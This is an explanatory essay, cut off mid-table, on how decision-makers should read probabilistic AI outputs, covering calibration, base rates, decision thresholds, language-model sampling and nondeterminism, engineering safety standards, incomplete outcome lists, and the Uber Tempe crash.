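# How people should interpret probabilistic AI outputs in high-stakes decisions

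## What an AI output is and what a decision-maker needs from it

Many AI systems work by prediction. Developers give a program many past cases (scans, loan histories, court records, written text), and the program extracts statistical regularities from them and applies those to new cases. The output may be a number, a coloured region on an image, a place in a ranking, a one-word label or several paragraphs of prose. All of these rest on estimates. Surgeons can use an output to choose how extensive an operation on an ovarian tumour should be. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and lenders when deciding whether to make a loan. Whoever receives the output has to decide what to believe about the case and then make a separate decision about what to do.

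### Score, probability, label, decision

A system that examines photographs of the retina for disease computes a score for each photograph, say 0.30. This score is different from the probability of disease, which is a claim about how often patients with such photographs turn out to be ill. The designers choose a cut-off that determines which label the screen displays, such as "no disease detected". The doctor decides whether to refer the patient or send her home, based partly on how bad a missed case would be, which can't be learned from the photograph.

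People easily confuse these four, and errors can arise in moving from one to the next. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain why a classifier's raw score may be a poor guide to the probability that its answer is right. Developers train such models mainly to give correct answers, so there is no reason to expect answers scored at 99.9% to be right more often than answers scored at 95%. The scores also add up to 100% across the available answers, whatever the input. Turning a probability into a label loses information. A patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and a patient with a 30% chance would both be labeled "not diseased", yet, as Rudner and Toner note, a doctor would probably treat them differently.

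Even a good probability is not a fact about the patient in the way that her blood pressure is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a person's predicted chance of finding a job, which depends on which facts the developers chose to record, which model they chose, and data about other people. A chatbot usually shows the reader no number. It builds its answer by drawing likely next words, and Stattr@k's *AI Doesn't Think. It Predicts* warns that an assured tone does not show that the content is right.

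### Calibration and ranking

A score can be read as a probability when it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of cases given a probability of 70% turn out true. If the share of patients rated at 70% who go on to have the outcome is not about 70%, the score is misleading, and *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) adds that this holds however well the model ranks patients. Checking calibration takes many patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

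A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population. If 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, the clinic could tell every patient that their risk is 1% and pass the counting test, but these predictions wouldn't help it choose whom to examine.

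Ranking is a separate ability, which researchers usually report as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

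In a validation study of 2 million patients, two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. A buyer comparing only how well they ranked patients would have slightly preferred NICE Framingham, but that model overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, the 2019 paper reports, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Readers of published studies often cannot compare models' calibration, because evaluations of machine-learning models omit it more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

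### A worked example on base rates

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a condition that affects 1% of them. It flags 90% of the people who have it and mistakenly flags 5% of those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not affected | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people with a flag, 90 have the condition, so a flagged person has about a 15% chance of being affected. The 90% in the system's description is instead the share of affected people who get a flag. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the unaffected group is 99 times larger, so even a small error rate produces many errors. The flag is still informative because it raises the chance from 1% to about 15%, and its absence lowers the chance to about 0.1%.

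The table also shows a problem with accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. This system labels 9,495 of 10,000 people correctly, or 95%. A system that never flagged anyone would miss everyone it was meant to find, yet it would label 9,900 people correctly, or 99%.

The same flag carries a different probability if the population changes. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, calculated this for a coronavirus rapid test that detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. A positive result meant a 2.0% chance of infection when 5 people in 10,000 were infected, and an 81.6% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 were (cited in Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*).

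Trained people find it hard to work out the probability of a disease from a test result. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 24 experienced physicians the figures for a bowel-cancer screening test and asked how likely cancer was after a positive result. The right answer was about 5%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, which describes the study, reports that 16 of another 24 physicians found the right answer when they received the same information as counts of people. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, stated only in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. The sample was small and came partly from two local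 hospitals, but the result is consistent with decades of earlier research.

### When to act

A 15% chance is well short of "probably". Whether it is enough to act on depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the outcome is real, C_A the cost of acting when there was no need, and C_M the cost of failing to act on a real case. Measure both against the right choice in the same circumstances, so that correct choices cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_A. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is better when

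p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_A,

which rearranges to

p > C_A / (C_A + C_M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The rule "act if it is more likely than not" makes sense only when the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and all 585 flagged people should get a follow-up examination, even though 85% of them are healthy. If the proposed action were instead an operation about as harmful as the missed disease, the threshold would be 50% and the same flag would not justify operating.

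Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of further testing, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) finds the same structure in bail, police searches, lending and fraud detection. Thresholds used in practice can be very low. The 2025 paper cites an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs once a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%.

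Data about tumours cannot determine C_A and C_M. When clinicians from different countries were asked what ADNEX risk threshold they would use for advanced surgery, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 needless operations for each malignant tumour treated, while one who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5. The two could agree on a patient's risk and still disagree about whether to operate. A system that displays only "high risk" has already applied a threshold, usually without the patient or the surgeon knowing what it is.

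*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that the formula counts the same harm twice when the "disease" is the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. In that case, the threshold applies to the risk of the event without treatment, and it equals the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events the treatment prevents. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of a clot without treatment is above 2.5%.

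Miscalibration also does harm when it puts patients on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) compared versions of one hypothetical model that ranked patients equally well (AUC 0.75) but overstated or understated their risk to different degrees. They used net benefit, which gives credit for each real case treated and subtracts a penalty for each needless treatment, weighted by the threshold. At a 5% threshold, the calibrated version scored 0.160, treating everyone without a model scored 0.158, and the version that understated risk most severely scored 0.092. A model can therefore rank patients fairly well and still leave them worse off than treating everyone would. But for a single fixed threshold, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with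 Clinical Priorities*, the probabilities need only fall on the correct side of it, so a doctor who treats at 5% would make the same decision whether the model reported 60% or 90%.

### What can undermine a good number

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the ones the model learned from. Distribution shift occurs when they don't. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then driven in a Boston winter. Shifts in medicine are harder to see. One model of coronary artery disease was built on patients from 18 European and American centres. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. A change in the base rate is the simplest kind of shift, and statisticians can sometimes correct for it.

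To check calibration, someone must also establish which cases "turned out true". The answers that developers treat as correct are the ground truth, and the procedure that produces them, such as a biopsy, a panel of experts or a later event, is the reference standard. A model can match its ground truth closely and still mislead users if the reference standard measured something other than what they care about.

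A decision-maker can overrely on an AI output by following it when it is wrong, or underrely on it by rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Agreement with a wrong output is weak evidence of overreliance, because the person may have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore infers reliance only where a person's first judgement differed from the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how common such unaided mistakes can be. Doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while doctors who never saw the suggestion still matched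 it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Both terms suit labels better than probabilities. A clinic that recalls all 585 flagged people follows a wrong flag 495 times, and each of those counts as overreliance under the bare definition. At a 5% threshold, however, every recall was still the right decision.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does severe harm that is hard to undo and falls on someone other than the person reading the output. For example, a judge who detains a defendant in effect sets C_A, but the defendant bears it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the worse error for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on her training and supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This argument is persuasive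 when the worker's training and supervision are sound. In the screening example, however, a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless examination, so ignoring a correct flag is the worse error.

Four kinds of evidence can inform how people should read these outputs. Mathematical and technical analysis can establish what a score guarantees under stated assumptions, but not whether a given hospital or court meets them. Controlled experiments can show whether seeing an output, or how it is presented, changes what people decide, but the participants are often volunteers judging invented cases with little at stake. Records from hospitals, courts, welfare offices and police forces document errors that affected real people, but seldom show what would have happened without the system. Field studies of how professionals decide which answers count as correct can show what a model has learned to predict,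 but researchers have done them in only a few places.

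## How AI outputs differ from the outputs of engineered systems

People often say AI outputs need special care because engineered systems are deterministic and AI is not. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that conventional software testing assumes the same input will always give the same output, and that this assumption fails for AI. Its example of conventional software is an online checkout, where an order either goes through or doesn't. Conffab's *Building AI Products In The Probabilistic Era* (2025) quotes an essay that compares the shift to AI with the move from Newtonian physics to quantum mechanics.

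Repeatability, having a specification and certainty about the world are three different properties, and a system can have one without the others. Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. A specification states in advance what the correct output is for each input. Certainty about the world would mean that a claim about a patient, a road or a defendant could not turn out false. A program that simulates a die gives different outputs on different runs, yet it has an exact specification: each number should come up one time in six, and a tester can check that it does. A weather model may give the same forecast every time someone runs it on the same data, yet that forecast may be a 70% chance of rain. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (Mao and Hong, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It argues that a program that always does the same thing shows only "computational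 repeatability" and good workmanship, and that its designers may still have reasoned with probabilities if the problem called for it.

### Repeatable outputs about uncertain facts

The numbers inside the system that scores retinal photographs no longer change once its developers stop training it. On the same hardware and software, it can score the same photograph 0.30 a thousand times in a row. Even if the score is calibrated, meaning that 30% of patients who receive it have the disease, repeating the calculation gives the doctor no new information about whether this patient does.

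A repeatable system can also be very sensitive to small changes in its input. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) separates variability, how much the response changes when the same input is repeated, from stability, how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Its example is a light that shows green above 50% and red otherwise. The light always treats 51% the same way, but a drift from 51% to 49% flips it. Similarly, if the cut-off for a label is 0.5, two photographs of one retina, taken a minute apart, might score 0.49 and 0.51 and receive opposite labels. Taking a second photograph can reveal this sensitivity, which rerunning the system on the first would miss.

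### How a language model picks its words

Chatbots vary their answers partly because their developers want them to. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

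The conversion uses a formula known as softmax. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by the total gives 66%, 24% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps between them.

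| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 66% | 86% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The formula cannot divide by zero, so software treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

The scores are the same in all three columns, but changing a setting raises the probability of the first token from 66% to 100%. If the three tokens were the names of drugs, that rise would happen without any change in the patient. The percentages describe how often the program will print each token, not how likely each drug is to be the right one.

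Small amounts of randomness also add up over a long answer. Even if the top token had a 99% chance at each of 100 steps, the chance that the program would choose it every time would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, explains why. The team sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's large language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

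All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true. But the model computes the scores for each new token from all the text so far, so one small difference can lead to many more.

The differences begin with computer arithmetic. Computers store most of a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. This rounding means that the order of additions can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one experiment, a list of eight numbers was shuffled 10,000 times and added up after each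 shuffle, which produced 102 different totals. A language model computes its scores from an enormous number of such sums, so when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is higher.

Rounding explains how the totals can differ, but not why the order of additions would change between identical requests. Thinking Machines found that the cause was not the parallel cores of a graphics processor finishing their work in an unpredictable order, although this is a popular explanation. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the result was exactly the same every time. The calculations that produce a language model's answer normally avoid operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

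The variation instead comes from other people's requests. A server groups the requests it is handling into a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the processor busy. To demonstrate this, the team multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. A user may therefore get one answer when the server is quiet and another when it is busy. The server is deterministic given everyone's requests, but each user sees only their own.

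The team fixed this by keeping the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, a property they call batch invariance. To do so, they rewrote three operations: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from different parts of the text. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

The fix made the system slower. The team timed a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one graphics processor. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a version with improved attention took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. The team had not tried hard to optimise it. The Feynman test used one prompt and one model, so its figure of 80 answers is weak evidence of how much other systems vary. But the before-and-after comparison is good evidence that engineers can remove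 this variation if they accept a slower system.

Repeatability is useful when someone disputes an output, because an auditor can rerun the request and see what the official saw. But the auditor needs the same version of the model, and Badagi and colleagues warn that cloud providers can update a model without the customer changing anything. A repeatable answer can also be wrong. If the highest score had gone to a token that began the wrong birthplace, the repaired system would have given the wrong birthplace 1,000 times. A nurse who asked such a system twice for a drug dose might take the second answer as confirmation, although it was bound to match the first. When answers are drawn randomly, disagreement among them can be a sign that the model's scores were close.

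### How engineers handle chance

Most classical engineering fields deal with probabilistic components "all of the time", as a commenter quoted by Conffab observes, and engineers have several well-developed ways of doing so. They might therefore object that their field was never as deterministic as people commonly claim.

An engineering tolerance sets how far a part can depart from its specified size and still be acceptable. No shaft measures exactly 20 mm, so a drawing might call for a diameter of 20 mm, plus or minus 0.02 mm.

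A safety factor is the ratio between the strength of a part and the load engineers expect it to carry. Suppose a factory's lifting cables break at 30 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the loads average 15 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 3. The safety factor is 2. If strength and load vary independently and follow bell curves, the margin between them averages 15 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. A cable breaks when the margin falls below zero, about 4.2 standard deviations below its average, which happens in roughly 1 lift in 60,000. If the cables broke at 20 kilonewtons on average instead, the safety factor would be 1.33 and about 8% of lifts would fail.

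Engineers use failure rates for parts that break down at unpredictable times. A pump that fails once per 100,000 hours has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Two such pumps have about a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, if the failures are independent. If contaminated fuel can stop both pumps, the true chance may be much higher.

These methods all rely on knowing what counts as a failure, though none gives certainty about a particular cable or flight. A pump, for example, has failed when it delivers less than its specified flow. In the general method Mao and Hong describe, engineers treat the gap between the actual and the expected output as a random quantity and use statistical laws to bound it. Engineers also state the conditions under which the bounds apply, such as the maximum load and temperature for a cable, and users can check whether those conditions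 are met.

### The missing specification

Mao and Hong argue that measuring how far an output deviates from the expected one fails for AI, because nobody can define the expected output in advance for most real-world inputs. This argument works well for written answers. If a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's history, many summaries would be acceptable, and Badagi and colleagues note that invalid responses may look as plausible as valid ones.

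The argument is overstated for classifiers. The retinal system has two labels, and an examination can often establish which one was right, so its developers can count its errors. But they have no rule that gives the right label for any photograph someone might take. If they could write one, they would have little need to train a model.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, follows explicit rules. It exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out their distance, relative altitude and closing speed. It then divides distance by closing speed to get the time until the aircraft meet, so two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. If the time falls below a limit set for that altitude, and the aircraft will also pass too close vertically, TCAS instructs the pilot to climb or descend. It coordinates with TCAS on the other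 aircraft so that the two manoeuvres do not conflict. The inputs are a few quantities with known ranges, and the outputs are a short list of instructions. An engineer can look up the instruction specified for each combination of inputs and check that the system gives it.

TCAS can still be wrong about nearby traffic, because it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder and an aircraft may report the wrong altitude. But its designers know about these limits and can document them in the manual.

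Suppose engineers train a model to find aircraft in camera images. The number of possible black-and-white images with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey has more than 2.4 million digits. The requirement "Detect every aircraft" states the model's purpose but doesn't specify which of those images contain one, so engineers have to test the model on a sample of images that people have labelled. If the sample contains 3,000 aircraft and the model misses none, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% of aircraft.

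This is a real failure rate, like the pump's, but it applies only to images from the same source as the sample. If none of the 3,000 aircraft had the sun behind it, the test doesn't measure how the model performs in that case. Engineers can often use physics to predict how a cable will behave under loads they haven't tested. For example, an undamaged cable that holds 20 kilonewtons will also hold 15. They have no comparable guarantee for a learned model. Larwood and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit cases where a small change to the input greatly changes the output, and that this weakness may be unavoidable.

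*Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) recommends using the test data as the working definition of what the system should do, and using the system only in situations where it can be checked against those data. In a hypothetical example, a company plans to sell a device in 30 countries but has data from only one. It sells the device there and runs pilot programmes in the other 29. McGregor and Hostetler acknowledge a "data paradox", since the best test data come from real use but developers need such data before they can justify real use. They advise starting with a narrow scope and widening it as data come in.

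The difference is one of degree. Specifications for conventional software have gaps too, and some AI tasks allow exact checks, as when a proof-checking program verifies a mathematical proof written by a model. In most medical, legal and administrative uses, AI outputs are harder to check.

### Standards for aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators have had to confront the missing specification. In conventional certification, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can trace every piece of code to a function the aircraft needs. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a new standard together. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the new standard addresses the problem that people cannot directly understand a learned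 model's complex design or trace its details to functional needs.

As of August 2025, the draft deals with this by limiting its scope. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in service. It also excludes functions above assurance level C, on a scale where A is the most demanding, which keeps learned models out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The presentation describes a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. "Correct" probably means that the model was judged to have met its performance requirements. It can hardly mean that every output is right, because the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error.

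EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group drafting the standard, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That description fits the draft poorly, because the draft covers only models that have stopped learning, and engineers can make those models repeatable. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target publication date has moved from June 2026 to the end of that year.

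The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also accepts that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", the conditions its makers intend it for. It also wants authorities to ask how operators will detect changes in the data and declining performance. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and added draft guidance in June 2026 on further techniques and on operations where no human user may be present.

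Much of the practical work remains to be done. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. Engineers must also show that they have described the operational domain well enough, which Larwood and colleagues call an open research question.

Road-vehicle standards take a similar approach. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers hazards from "output insufficiencies", so it treats an inadequate output as a safety risk in its own right. The draft had sections on managing uncertainty and on defining the range of inputs more precisely.

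On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation relies on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must support the argument with simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case can cover situations that no list of tests would include, but its value depends on how critically reviewers read it.

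One of EASA's principles would carry over well to hospitals and public offices. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its outputs without that check. Many screening programmes fall partly under each condition. A clinic that follows up every positive label with an examination checks for false alarms, but unless it also examines some patients with negative labels, it relies entirely on the tool not to miss cases.

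## Why the probable outcomes are not all the possible ones

A classifier gives probabilities only to the outcomes its developers listed, which form its outcome space. If an outcome has no probability on the screen, its probability may be negligible, or the developers may not have listed it. A clinic that relies on the tool not to miss cases therefore also relies on that list.

### How an unlisted outcome gets zero

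Let the outcome space contain K outcomes, and let p_i be the probability that the model gives to outcome i. Each p_i is at least zero, and

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K = 1.

This holds whatever the developers left out. Since the listed outcomes use up the whole 100%, any other outcome gets exactly zero.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has three labels: pneumonia, heart failure and no disease. A patient has a collapsed lung. The classifier gives the labels scores of −8, −10 and −11. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into percentages, converts these to about 84%, 11% and 4%. Scores of 8, 6 and 5 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. So even if very low scores were a sign that the image matched none of the labels, the percentages would not show it, and the doctor would still see "pneumonia, 84%".

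That 84% is at best a conditional probability, the chance of pneumonia given that the patient has one of the three listed conditions. If r is the chance that she has something else, the chance of pneumonia is (1 − r) × 84%. With r at 5%, it falls only to about 80%, but the chance of an unlisted condition rises from 0% to 5%. If missing such a condition is 99 times as bad as a needless second examination, the decision threshold is 1%, so the doctor should order the examination even though nothing on the screen suggests it.

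If an outcome starts with a probability of zero, new evidence cannot raise it. Bayes' rule updates each outcome's probability by multiplying it by a number that reflects how well the outcome explains the evidence, and zero times any number is still zero. A program that starts with the classifier's three probabilities and updates them with blood tests and symptoms will never conclude that the patient has a collapsed lung. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who implored the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

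The obvious remedy, a fourth label for "none of the above", is hard to train because a model learns a label from examples, and developers rarely have examples of everything that might turn up. Rudner and Toner illustrate this with a program that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. Developers can train a model to report high uncertainty on a second set of unfamiliar images, but it may still report low uncertainty on images from another hospital's scanner. They can also compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning, but all the models may make the same mistake.

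Developers can make a list of outcomes logically complete by using a label and its opposite, such as "disease" and "no disease" for eye scans. But if the training data covered only one disease, the model may label an eye with a different disease "no disease", and the patient may be sent home.

### Other ways a possible outcome disappears

A model can also list an outcome but give it almost no probability because the training data held few examples of it. Suppose 2 of 100,000 training images show a rare tumour. A model that never predicts the tumour makes only two errors by leaving it out, so training does little to correct the omission. A tiny probability may be right for a general clinic where the tumour is just as rare, but it would be far too low at a specialist centre where 1 patient in 200 has it.

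The model may also give an outcome a high probability while the display leaves it out. If a model computes 55% for a benign cyst, 40% for a tumour and 5% for an infection, a screen that shows only the top answer reads "benign cyst". This is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the model has already computed the 40%. A designer need only show it, or show a prediction set, which is a list of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Giving a rare tumour the right probability takes more data or a correction for the local base rate, and an outcome missing from the model's list of possible outcomes will stay missing until someone thinks of it.

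### Theories of possibility and the incomplete list

Economists, mathematicians and engineers studied incomplete lists of outcomes long before machine learning. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. For example, champagne makers don't know which bottles will burst, but they know roughly what share will, so they can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A business decision, however, may be so unlike earlier ones that there are no similar cases from which to estimate the chance of success. Uncertainty in Knight's sense is different from an incomplete list, because someone may be able to name every outcome and still have no basis for the probabilities.

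The British economist G. L. S. Shackle, writing from the 1940s to the 1960s, objected to using probabilities when the possible outcomes can't all be listed. Probabilities must add up to 1, so they require a complete list, and a person facing an open future can complete it only by adding a "residual hypothesis" that stands for everything she has not thought of. If a doctor has divided all her probability among three diagnoses and a colleague suggests a fourth, she must take some away from the first three, although she has learned nothing against them. Shackle proposed measuring potential surprise instead, meaning how surprised a person would be if the outcome occurred. Several rival outcomes can each have zero potential surprise, and adding another doesn't change the rest. But potential surprise can't be used to calculate an expected loss, which the decision threshold depends on.

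Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, developed a mathematical treatment of possibility, separate from probability, in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978). His example is the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of a number is how easily Hans could eat that many, on a scale from 0 to 1. We might estimate its probability by watching him for 100 days.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
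|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat four eggs, but he never does. The probabilities add up to 1, while the possibilities don't have to. The possibility that one of several outcomes occurs is simply the largest of their separate possibilities. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed the theory in the 1980s and added a measure of necessity: an event is necessary to the degree that its opposite is impossible. For any event A, the three measures should satisfy

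necessity of A ≤ probability of A ≤ possibility of A.

An event's possibility must therefore be at least as high as its probability, but an event with a possibility of 1 can have a probability of 0. In the table, "more than three eggs" is such an event. A cook who stocked the kitchen using only the probabilities in the bottom row would not have enough eggs if Hans wanted more than three.

Possibility theory helps people distinguish an outcome that has not happened in their data from one that cannot happen. It does not supply the missing outcomes, so someone still has to list them and judge how possible each one is. A doctor also still needs probabilities to choose between two diagnoses that are both fully possible.

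Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick took a more practical approach in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined a risk analysis as a set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Critics of nuclear safety studies had objected that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the ones to fear are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an entry for all other scenarios. This makes the list formally complete, but the analyst still has to estimate how likely that entry is. One piece of evidence for the estimate is that no such scenario has happened so far.

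### What a clean record can rule out

Statisticians can work out how much such a record is worth. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound on p is the value that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If a hospital tested a tool on 300 patients without a mistake and then used it on 20,000 patients a year, it could not rule out 200 mistakes a year. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

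As with the 3,000 aircraft in the camera test, the bound applies only to cases like those already tested.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

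The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk or to "other" objects, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

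| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
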